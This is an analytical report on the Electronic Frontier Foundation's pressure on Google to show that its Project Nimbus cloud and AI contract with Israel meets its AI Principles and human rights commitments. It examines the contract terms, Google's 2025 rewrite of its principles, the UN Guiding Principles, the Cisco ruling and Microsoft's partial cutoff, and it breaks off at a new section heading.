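# EFF's call for Google to honor its human rights commitments in Project Nimbus

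## The Project Nimbus contract and what Google had promised

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and artificial intelligence services. The two companies won it in April 2021 for a reported combined $1.2 billion, and the military was among the intended users from the start. Since August 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, has pressed Google to show that this work complies with the company's AI Principles, its public rules for AI work, and with its pledge to respect human rights. Whether EFF has a case depends on what Google sold and exactly what it promised.

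### The contract

Israel's Finance Ministry began Project Nimbus at the start of 2019. *Nimbus Tender*, the Israeli Government Procurement Administration's official page on the project, lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the bodies that worked on it with the Finance Ministry. On April 21, 2021, the government announced that Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had won the tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Orbach (2021) reported in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* that Oracle and Microsoft had gone to court the week before to delay the announcement.

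The contract's often-repeated price is approximate. The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* put the tender at 4 billion shekels, or $1.2 billion. *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*, in the business daily Globes, gave 4 billion shekels as the estimated cost of setting up the cloud sites. When the government signed the deal in May, Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) put it only at "more than $1 billion".

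Google announced its part of the deal on May 25, 2021. Daniels (2021), a Google Cloud vice president, wrote in *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* that the company would help with public sector challenges, "including in healthcare, transportation, and education". Google would provide the services to all government entities, and universities, health organizations and municipalities could also use them. The initial term is seven years, and Israel may extend it to a total of 23 years.

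Daniels did not mention the military, but the Finance Ministry's announcement, quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), named "the government, the defense establishment and others" as users. The two descriptions are compatible, since a defense ministry is a government entity, but someone who read only Google's would picture hospitals and schools.

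The tender required the companies to keep the data inside Israel. According to Calcalist's *Google launches new Cloud Region in Israel*, Google opened its Tel Aviv "region" (a cluster of data centers) in 2022, and private companies can also use it. Data stored there is subject to Israeli law, and the contract also restricts Google's freedom to cut off service.

### What a cloud provider does, and what it sees

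A cloud provider rents out computers. A ministry can keep its files and programs on the provider's machines instead of its own and reach them over a network. The provider supplies the buildings, the hardware and a catalog of ready-made software, and bills for what the customer uses. The customer decides what to store and run. The industry calls any such program or body of data a workload.

A provider can see from billing records which services an account uses, how heavily and when, but not whose faces are in a customer's photographs. Business customers generally want this limit, and Israel certainly did. Boaz Maoz, then Google Cloud's director for Israel, told Calcalist in July 2021 that the state alone would decide what happens to its information. His remark became the headline of Orbach (2021), *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*.

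An anonymous Google employee told The Intercept in 2022 that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". That is probably too strong, since billing gives Google some information about what customers use. But Google had reached a similar view before it signed the contract, according to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

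### The AI services on offer

Most of what the public knows about the AI in Nimbus's early years comes from training slides and videos. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who directs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, found the address of a training portal in Israeli contracting documents and passed it to The Intercept. The materials covered the full range of machine learning tools on Google's cloud, including face detection, automatic image sorting, object tracking, and sentiment analysis, which purports to read emotion from pictures, speech, or writing.

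Most of the slides were standard Google teaching material, and none specified how Israel would use the tools. They mentioned training for particular agencies, such as the Ministry of Defense. The slides are good evidence of which tools Israeli agencies could use, but no evidence that any agency used a particular tool for a particular purpose.

Cloud Vision, one of the products, is a model that Google has already trained and limited so that it can find a face in an image but not identify the person. Another product, AutoML, lets customers train a new model on their own data for nearly any purpose, so the limit on Cloud Vision does not apply. Customers can also download the finished model and run it on a camera or phone, disconnected from the cloud. Liz O'Sullivan, who headed the AI auditing startup Parity, told The Intercept that in such a case "Google may not even know it's happening".

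The tools were also unreliable at the time. In one demonstration, Cloud Vision labeled a picture of the grinning face at the gate of Sydney's Luna Park as an amusement park with 64 percent confidence and as a place of worship with 83 percent confidence. When someone in a webinar for Nimbus users asked whether the system could detect lying, a Google engineer said that in principle it could. A Google worker who later reviewed the exchange thought the answer should have been no, because no such technology exists.

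### The AI Principles of 2018

Google wrote its AI Principles while employees were protesting its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which it had developed AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and in May dozens resigned, as Kelleher (2018) recounted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google published the principles that June and did not renew the Maven contract.

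Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Besides seven general objectives, it listed four areas in which it would not "design or deploy" AI:

1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
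2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so its commitments did not rule out military customers. The weapons and human rights items also refer to a technology's purpose, and a general cloud service has no single purpose. Google could therefore arguably sell one to an army without breaching either item, unless "implementation" and "deploy" cover what the customer does with it.

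Google had recognized this problem in its seventh objective, which promised to work to limit "potentially harmful or abusive applications" and to evaluate likely uses by four factors: how close a technology is to a harmful use or how easily someone could adapt it to one; whether it is unique or widely available; how large its effect would be; and whether Google was supplying general tools, integrating tools for a customer, or building something custom. On the last factor, a system built for one security agency raises far more concern than an off-the-shelf image labeler.

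It is unclear how far Google applied these commitments to cloud sales. An employee told The Intercept that the company interpreted the principles so narrowly that they did not cover organizations buying Google Cloud services. If that is right, the promise about harmful applications did very little to limit how cloud customers used Google's AI.

### The human rights statement

Google's other promise is broader and does not depend on AI. On its *Human Rights* page, Google commits to "upholding the standards established in" the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the Global Network Initiative Principles in "everything we do". A central Human Rights Program is responsible for meeting the commitment across all products, which Google says include Cloud. The program also manages human rights impact assessments, which examine how a particular product, contract or market may affect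 people's rights. Google repeated the commitment in a reply to a UN working group that had asked about its operations in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks company conduct, has published the reply.

Walden (2022), Google's global head of human rights, wrote more specifically in *Our ongoing commitment to human rights* that human rights due diligence informs the company's planning "when we expand Google Cloud infrastructure into new countries". She published the post in December 2022, the year the Tel Aviv region opened. It does not mention Israel, but the practice as described should have covered that opening.

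Google is a founding member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with civil society groups, academics and investors. The GNI Principles concern privacy and free expression, so they apply much more to surveillance than to the choice of military targets. Members undergo periodic independent assessment. Walden reported that in Google's fourth assessment, in 2022, the GNI found good-faith efforts to implement the principles, "with improvement over time". That finding covers Google's systems as a whole and does not settle whether Google handled any one contract well.

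### What the UN Guiding Principles require

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011. Under the United Nations text, a company should "know and show" that it respects human rights, and the means is human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps:

1. Assess the actual and potential harm to people, with help from human rights experts and consultation with those whom the business may affect.
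2. Act on the findings, which includes giving someone in the company the responsibility and the budget to do so.
3. Track whether the response works.
4. Communicate how the company is addressing the harm.

The assessment has to cover risk to the people whose rights are at stake, not just risk to the company. In an armed conflict, the company should also respect the standards of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought.

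A company should also start the process as early as possible, because it can raise or lower the risks while it is still drafting the contract. It should repeat the assessment before major decisions, when conditions change, and periodically for as long as the relationship lasts. For Nimbus, the standard would require an assessment before the signing in May 2021 and at least one more after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

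A company's responsibilities also depend on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm through its own activities, it should stop, address the harm and help to repair it. If it has not contributed, but its product is directly linked to the harm through a customer, it should try to prevent or reduce the harm and has no duty to repair it. What it should do in that situation depends largely on its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does.

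If a security agency runs an unlawful surveillance program, a provider that builds a custom tool for the program is probably contributing to the harm, while one that sells the agency the same storage it sells to everyone may only be linked to the harm. The boundary is not sharp, and under the UN text a company's "activities" include omissions as well as actions, so a provider cannot assume that it avoids contributing by doing nothing.

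The Guiding Principles are not binding law. Backer's (2024) commentary reproduces the clause that rules out reading them "as creating new international law obligations". The responsibility they set out is separate from legal liability, which remains largely a matter for national law. A company that ignores them breaks no treaty, though a court could still hold it liable under other law for complicity in a crime. The claim against Google here is that it said it would follow them.

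### The rewrite of February 2025

On February 4, 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter set. The list of applications it would not pursue is gone.

| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm | No AI likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
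| Weapons | Ruled out | No mention |
| Surveillance | Ruled out where it violates accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align with them |
| Customers' likely uses | Four factors for judging them | No equivalent |
| Monitoring | After deployment, "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" monitoring to reduce harmful outcomes |

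Both versions of Google's *AI Principles* use the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The 2018 version used it to identify things that Google would not build. The current version lists it alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility" as one of three things with which the company's oversight should align. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights dismissed the new wording as "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). EPIC, a US privacy group, was similarly critical in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and EFF urged Google to reverse course.

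"Almost meaningless" goes a little too far, because Google added a commitment to due diligence, which the 2018 principles did not mention and which is the central requirement of the UN standard Google says it upholds. But Google also dropped a set of outcomes that outsiders could check against a product, and they can check its due diligence process only if Google publishes something about it.

Google explained the change in a post that Common Dreams (2025) reproduced. The company wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". That is a reason to work with democratic governments on defense, but it is harder to see why Google therefore had to drop a promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

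The 2025 wording was still in force in the autumn of 2026. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, had recorded no change to the principles page from when it began tracking the page to its latest capture on October 21, 2026. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google executives Richardson and King (2026) described the principles in February 2026 as the "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions.

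Google's human rights statement did not change when the company rewrote its AI rules. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) quoted the commitment to the UN Guiding Principles and the GNI Principles in July 2025, and the same sentence was on Google's site in January 2026. Google's promise of human rights due diligence on cloud work therefore does not depend on either the AI rules under which it signed the Nimbus contract or those under which it now carries the contract out.

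## EFF's argument and its letters to Google

EFF has made its case on its blog, Deeplinks, and in letters to Google. In 2024 it asked Google for information. By April 2026 Google had still not answered EFF's questions, and EFF wanted it to suspend services wherever there was a credible risk of serious harm.

### The first post and the letter of September 2024

In August 2024 EFF called on Google and Amazon to disclose what they supplied to Israeli forces fighting in Gaza. It argued that without this information the public could not tell whether the companies were meeting UN standards or their own. EFF cited press reports that the Israeli military used commercial clouds for intelligence work. It also cited a consulting deal, built around the Nimbus platform, that Google signed with Israel's Ministry of Defense in March 2024. Because this was five months into the war, EFF thought Google could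 not claim that circumstances had simply changed since it signed the Nimbus contract in 2021.

The post contains two errors. EFF called Nimbus a "joint contract with the Israeli military", but the customer is the Israeli government as a whole, and EFF's next sentence quoted the Finance Ministry to that effect. The second error is in a long quotation from Google's human rights statement, which begins in the first person ("we are guided by") but ends with a sentence that starts "Google goes further in the case of AI technologies". That last sentence is almost certainly EFF's summary of the AI Principles, included in the quotation by mistake.

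The quotation is also a loose summary of Google's 2018 principles. According to EFF, Google promised not to build AI that would "gather or use information for surveillance", but the principles ruled out only surveillance that violates accepted norms. A reader who trusted the quotation would think Google had given up surveillance technology altogether. The errors barely weaken the argument, because EFF got both points right in the letter that followed.

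Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, sent a letter to Alexandra Walden, Google's global head of human rights, on September 27, 2024. In the letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus*, Cohn tied seven groups of questions to standards Google had said it would follow.

| Standard cited | What Cohn asked |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles | How does Google keep its AI out of surveillance that violates accepted norms? Does it deny Israeli officers' statements about using its cloud? |
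| UN Principle 11, GNI 2.7 | What checks did Google make before signing, and what has it done since the press reports of abuse? Which technologies did it supply? |
| UN Principle 13 | Which ministries, agencies and private entities have access? |
| UN Principle 19 | What has Google done to reduce harm, and what reports of violations has it received? |
| UN Principle 12 | Has Google ensured that the work does not infringe Palestinians' rights? |
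| UN Principle 17, GNI 2.4 | What continuing due diligence has Google done, and what does it plan? |
| UN Principles 18 and 21, GNI 2.5 | Did Google consult outside experts and Palestinians, and will it publish any reviews? |

Cohn expected Google to cite confidentiality. She asked it to confirm if the contract prevented it from naming technologies or agencies, and to say whether confidentiality also limited what Google itself knew about who was using its services. Even a partial answer to the second question would have been useful, since a supplier can hardly assess the risk its users pose without knowing who they are.

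Some of the requests go further than the standards they rely on. Cohn invoked Principle 13 in asking for a public list of clients, but that principle concerns preventing harm through business relationships and does not require a company to name its customers. Principle 21 is a stronger basis for disclosure. Under it, companies whose operations pose a risk of severe harm should report formally on how they address that risk, though they can withhold information protected by legitimate commercial confidentiality. That supports a public account of Google's due diligence on Nimbus, but probably not a full customer list.

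Cohn set a deadline of November 1 and warned that EFF would publish the letter if Google did not reply. EFF sent Amazon nearly the same questions with the same deadline. Neither company answered in time.

### From disclosure to suspension

EFF published both letters in December 2024 and reduced its requests to three, all for information. It asked Google to disclose the scope of the work, provide evidence of risk assessments, and explain its response to credible reports of misuse. Cohn's letter had ended with the hope that Google would also "cease any contribution it is making to human rights abuses", but neither the letter nor the December post specified which services Google should stop providing.

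When Google rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025, EFF treated the change as more evidence that the company was abandoning its commitments. It also suggested that users decide "who deserves their business".

That autumn EFF sent Google and Amazon updated letters. Neither gave a substantive response, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request. By then Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. EFF, which had earlier asked Google what it was doing, now urged both companies to "at the very least, do the same".

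The fullest version of the demands came on April 2, 2026, in EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026), by Betty Gedlu. Gedlu reported that Google had "repeatedly promised to respond to our questions" but had taken no meaningful action in the year and a half since the first letter. Amazon had ignored the letters completely. EFF now wanted both companies to:

1. Commission an independent human rights impact assessment of Nimbus and publish it.
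2. Explain publicly how they check that high-risk government contracts, Nimbus above all, comply with their AI principles, and how they enforce those principles.
3. Promise to suspend or restrict services once a serious violation of human rights is a credible risk, without waiting for definitive proof of misuse.

The last demand goes beyond what Microsoft did, because Microsoft acted only after it had found evidence. Gedlu and Cohn compared the companies again on May 19, 2026, in EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026). They wrote that neither Google nor Amazon had been as responsive or accountable as Microsoft, and ended by asking the two companies, "If Microsoft can do it, why can't you?" On the same day, lawyers sent Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026) to Google's chief executive,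 with a copy to Walden.

EFF does not set its argument out in steps, but it depends on three claims:

1. Google publicly promised to respect human rights, and people may rely on that promise.
2. Credible reports link its services to abuses of Palestinians' rights.
3. A credible risk of abuse obliges Google to act, even without proof.

### Relying on a promise that Google has rewritten

A critic could reply to EFF's first claim that no law required Google to adopt its AI Principles or its human rights statement, so Google is free to amend them. Google amended the AI Principles in February 2025.

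Google made its human rights promise voluntarily, but that is little excuse for breaking it. Most promises are voluntary, and Google presumably made this one because it wanted customers and employees to believe it. Because the promise was voluntary, though, outsiders have few ways to enforce it. EFF blurred the difference between a voluntary promise and a legal duty in December 2024, when it called transparency "an ethical and legal obligation". The UN Guiding Principles are not binding law, and EFF named no statute that required Google to answer.

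The rewrite of the AI Principles matters more, but only one of Cohn's seven groups of questions relied on them. The others cited the UN and GNI standards, which Google still says it upholds. The surveillance pledge was also in force when Google signed the contract and for almost four years afterward, so it is still fair to ask Google how it kept the pledge during that time.

Gedlu conceded that the AI Principles in force since February 2025 "no longer explicitly commit Google to avoiding entire categories of harmful use", but she read the remaining wording as still requiring Google to assess foreseeable risks, monitor rigorously and reduce harm throughout the life of a product. This is a fair reading, and if Google disclosed its monitoring and enforcement methods, as EFF demands, outsiders could judge whether it complies. EFF's first claim holds up, mostly because of the human rights statement.

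### What the reports establish

EFF's second claim is weaker. In 2024 it relied mainly on two press investigations, neither of which tied Google's part of Nimbus to a specific abuse. The New York Times reported in March 2024 on Israel's use of face recognition in Gaza, but the Google product involved was Google Photos, a consumer service that EFF described as being used "alongside" Nimbus.

The other investigation, by +972 Magazine and Local Call in August 2024, was more relevant, but its most specific finding, as EFF summarized it, concerned intelligence files on Amazon's cloud. The evidence about Google was an Israeli commander's talk about using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI, which showed the logos of Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft on screen. That is decent evidence that the military used Google's cloud, but it doesn't show for what purpose.

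EFF's wording sometimes went beyond these limits. In December 2024 it said the companies' technologies were "at the heart of this surveillance scheme" and cited two reported Israeli targeting programs, Lavender and Where's Daddy, without showing that either ran on Nimbus. Two months later it stated as fact that Nimbus had involved storing and analyzing data from mass surveillance.

Gedlu was more careful in April 2026, acknowledging that conclusive public evidence "has not yet emerged for all the companies". Microsoft is the only supplier whose case EFF treats as demonstrated, so Google must be among the companies without such evidence.

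EFF responds that outsiders cannot be expected to produce proof when the companies and the Israeli government control nearly all the information. In December, it also wrote that it had hoped the companies would explain where EFF, or the reporting it used, was wrong. Google passed up this direct opportunity to correct the reports, but that is not evidence of abuse, since a company's contract might require it to keep quiet. EFF can defend the more modest claim that the reports point to a credible risk of serious misuse of Google's services. Whether that is enough depends on what EFF wants Google to do.

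### Acting on risk without proof

A credible risk of harm is clearly enough to warrant an impact assessment. The UN standard covers potential as well as actual harm, and waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. Gedlu also argued that customers can adapt cloud and AI systems to new purposes without the vendor's knowledge, so vendors have to assess the risks beforehand. EFF is right on this point, and its demand for a published impact assessment does not depend on the disputed evidence.

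Suspension is harder to justify on risk alone. Under the UN standard, a company should first use its leverage over a customer. If it has none and cannot get more, it should consider leaving, and weigh the harm that leaving would do. Nimbus also serves hospitals and universities, so a complete shutdown could hurt many people uninvolved in the war. EFF's phrase "suspending or restricting services" allows for a narrower response.

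EFF has not defined "credible risk" or proposed who should judge it. Any army fighting in a populated area poses some credible risk of serious harm to civilians. Taken literally, the demand could stop cloud companies from serving almost any military at war. If EFF means something narrower, it needs to explain which risks would count.

Another objection to EFF's argument is that much of Nimbus is general-purpose storage and computing of the kind that Google sells to any business. EFF's own position partly supports this objection. In the August 2024 post, it wrote that it "has long maintained" that misuse of general-purpose technology alone should not create liability. EFF replied that companies still should not intentionally provide specific services that facilitate abuse, and that they must not "willfully blind themselves" to how customers use their technology. Its example of a specific service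 was the surveillance system that Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, allegedly built for China.

### The Cisco case

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement persecuted by the Chinese government, sued Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had custom-built parts of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance network to identify and track them, knowing that this would lead to detention and torture. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) described a 2008 company presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco's lawyer told the justices that the company "vigorously disputes" the allegations, according to the Associated Press, and the evidence was never tested at trial. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, maintained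 that the company had "lawfully sold networking hardware and software".

A district judge dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in 2023. EFF summarized the appeals ruling as saying that a company could be liable for aiding abuses if it knew its assistance helped them, even if that was not its purpose and the technology also had legitimate uses. In March 2026, EFF filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs at the Supreme Court. In the brief, EFF distinguished Cisco from a company that "merely provided routers or other general-purpose technologies", which kept its argument consistent with its older position on liability.

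The plaintiffs lost on June 23, 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), dealt with two laws:

- The Alien Tort Statute, from 1789, gives federal courts jurisdiction over suits by foreign nationals for violations of international law. The majority held that judges may not create new rights to sue under it, so there can be no liability for aiding such violations either.
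- The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. The majority held that this does not extend to someone who merely aids the torturer.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. It also did not decide whether knowledge is enough for liability, because it had excluded that question when it agreed in January to hear the case. David Scheffer, a former U.S. war crimes ambassador who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence.

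There is little disagreement about the decision's practical effect. Batt (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that it had "all but eliminated" suits against technology companies under the two laws. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), written from the perspective of companies facing such suits, reaches much the same conclusion.

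Cohn's letter to Google cited the Ninth Circuit's decision as confirmation that surveillance technology can facilitate abuses. That decision no longer stands, so EFF has lost one support for its argument. The danger is unchanged, and the later ruling has no bearing on whether Google should keep its own promises. If anything, those promises now matter more, because victims have fewer ways to hold an American supplier to account in court.

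The comparison with Cisco does not help EFF's case much. Cisco allegedly built a tool to find the members of one religious group, and EFF has pointed to nothing comparable that Google built for Israel. The consulting deal of March 2024 comes closest, because consultants work on a particular customer's needs, but advising a ministry on a cloud platform is very different from building a system to identify religious believers.

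EFF has to rely mostly on a charge of willful blindness, which in law generally means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. The charge has some basis, since The Intercept found that Google knew before signing that it could not control what Israel did with the technology. Google could answer that it stays out of all business customers' files to protect their privacy, not to avoid learning of misuse. EFF, as a privacy group, would presumably not want Google reading those files. The dispute then depends on whether a cloud company can investigate misuse without opening its customer's data.

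### Microsoft's inquiry and partial cutoff

Microsoft showed that a cloud provider can enforce its terms, at least to some extent. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibited such use. On September 25, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

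The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Google must have similar records for Nimbus, so it can investigate even though it cannot see inside a customer's data.

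EFF somewhat overstated Microsoft's findings. Gedlu wrote that Microsoft had found its client "was indeed misusing its services", while Smith said only that it had found evidence that "supports elements of The Guardian's reporting". Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left those findings unchanged when the inquiry ended. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) dates the announcement to June 4, 2026. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to reexamine what should trigger extra due diligence in conflict zones. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that nobody had examined what the stored data contained.

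The inquiry also began with a leak. EFF noted in its October 2025 post that an earlier review by the same law firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources "had information we could not access". EFF concludes that a company that waits for a leak acts only after the harm is done. The case also shows that Google could search its own records in good faith, find nothing, and be wrong. An assessment that drew on outside experts and affected Palestinians, as Cohn's letter envisaged, would have a better chance of finding any misuse.

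The comparison with Microsoft is weakest on the cutoff. Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender and described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one under its ordinary terms of service. But the Nimbus contract bars its providers from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities, as Breese (2026) noted in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Microsoft also worried about legal exposure in Europe, where it held some of the ministry's data. The Nimbus data centers, by contrast, are in Israel.

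Google may therefore be unable to follow Microsoft in suspending services because it signed away the right to do so. That would explain a failure to suspend services, but hardly a failure to investigate. It is also an awkward defense for a company that says it upholds the UN standard, which calls for due diligence early enough to influence a contract's terms.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft's cutoff reduced surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. In May 2026 Globes cited estimates that defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. These reports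 could suggest that one company's withdrawal achieves little. If the estimates are right, Google also took on more defense work after a competitor had publicly cut off a military unit over surveillance. The UN standard calls for a new assessment when circumstances change in that way.

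## Google's account compared with the contract documents

Google has described Project Nimbus in almost the same words since 2024. A spokesperson told Wired that July that the contract "is for workloads running on our commercial cloud by Israeli government ministries", which agree to follow Google's Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy. Google gave Time the same sentence in August, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*. Google also says the contract is "not directed at" what it calls "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

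Google's standard rules, if they apply to Project Nimbus, forbid customers to violate other people's legal rights, use the cloud for anything "invasive", or run anything that could cause death or serious injury. An army that used Google's cloud to choose bombing targets would almost certainly break them.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees the same account at a staff meeting on October 30, 2024, when one asked how Google kept Nimbus consistent with its AI Principles. Walker replied that the contract was "designed and directed at our public cloud work", not at classified military information, and that both policies covered everything on the public cloud. "I can assure you that we take all this seriously," he said. Because Walker answered a question about the AI Principles with contract terms, his assurance depends heavily on whether those terms apply.

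Google's phrase "directed at" describes the use the seller intends, not what the buyer may do. A contract intended for tax records and school timetables can still allow a defense ministry to upload surveillance files. Google also limits its assurance about military workloads to those "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". An army's payroll falls outside that description, so Google could truthfully give the assurance with the military as a customer.

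### Which terms apply

Israel published a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement portal that is difficult to reconcile with Google's account. According to the overview, the government has "adjusted" both companies' service agreements, and the resulting Adjusted Terms of Service completely replace the companies' usual terms. The government may also make "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalog. Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. In principle, they could be nearly identical to Google's standard terms.

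Other documents make that unlikely. In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that a winning bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel would be able to change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. A separate document on the Nimbus marketplace, where agencies can get other companies' software, excludes restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules". That clause applies to the marketplace, not to Google's own services.

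In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Finance Ministry files that included a final version of the contract. +972 reported that a ministry analysis listed only three limits on Israel's use of the services: it must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. None of these would protect Palestinians from surveillance that Israeli law allows. According to a government memo written several months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to those of the contract.

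The Israeli government did agree to Google's Acceptable Use Policy, according to The Intercept's account of a second internal Google report, which employees drafted after the company won the bid. But if Google's terms conflict with Israel's requirements, the interpretation "most advantageous to the customer" prevails. The ministries may therefore have accepted the policy, as Google keeps saying, under a contract that overrides it whenever the two sides disagree.

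The second report also suggests that Google did not see the policy as a human rights safeguard. It says Israel was unlikely to break the policy because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". "Harmful content" here apparently meant things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. Walker later cited the same policy to employees worried about human rights.

### What Google could see and stop

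Google had studied the risks in January 2021, three months before it won the tender. The New York Times first reported parts of its internal report, and The Intercept later revealed more. The report warned that Google's cloud "could be used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations", including in the West Bank. It said Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict what the government moved to the cloud, including data from the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence service.

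Google had also hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. BSR recommended that Google withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. This advice was practically incompatible with the tender, because the Israeli government was entitled to use every service in the catalog and could give its army the AI tools. The terms were not negotiable, so Google could only choose whether to bid. The internal report recommended getting "additional assurances" against abuse if Google went ahead, but it is unclear whether Israel gave any.

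Google had a strong commercial reason to bid. It estimated that a data center built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. The estimate far exceeds the reported value of Nimbus because it includes sales to the financial sector and to companies such as the drugmaker Teva. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to be informed of the risks and approve the contract personally.

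The leak partly answers Cindy Cohn's questions about what Google checked before signing and whether it consulted outside experts. Google assessed the risks and paid for outside advice, so the title of the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* is too harsh. But the contract obstructed the rest of the process that the UN Guiding Principles call for, because Google could do little about the risks it had found and could barely track them.

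The internal reports also support part of Google's public account. They describe Nimbus as a contract for unclassified work and mention a second contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified workloads, so Google is probably right that Nimbus is not meant for classified material. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite. However, the unclassified work under Nimbus was to include workloads from the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, and unclassified work can still harm people.

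Nimbus also involved unusually close cooperation with Israeli security agencies. Google was to form a team of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information it could not share with the rest of the company and hold "joint drills" with the agencies for specific threats. Its job may have been mainly to protect the data centers, but according to the first report, Google's cloud business had no such arrangement with any other country.

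Google's power to stop a harmful use looks equally limited. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer in 2021 whether a company could terminate service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." According to the October 2025 investigation, the final contract forbids the companies from cutting Israel off, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that cut it off anyway would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

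The Israeli business daily Globes attacked that investigation as hostile to Israel but described the contract in much the same way. Its article *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* defended the terms as typical of deals in which a state is a preferred customer. It mentioned "heavy sanctions" for companies that withdraw unilaterally and an arbitration system for disputes, where Google can take a complaint.

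### When a foreign court asks for data

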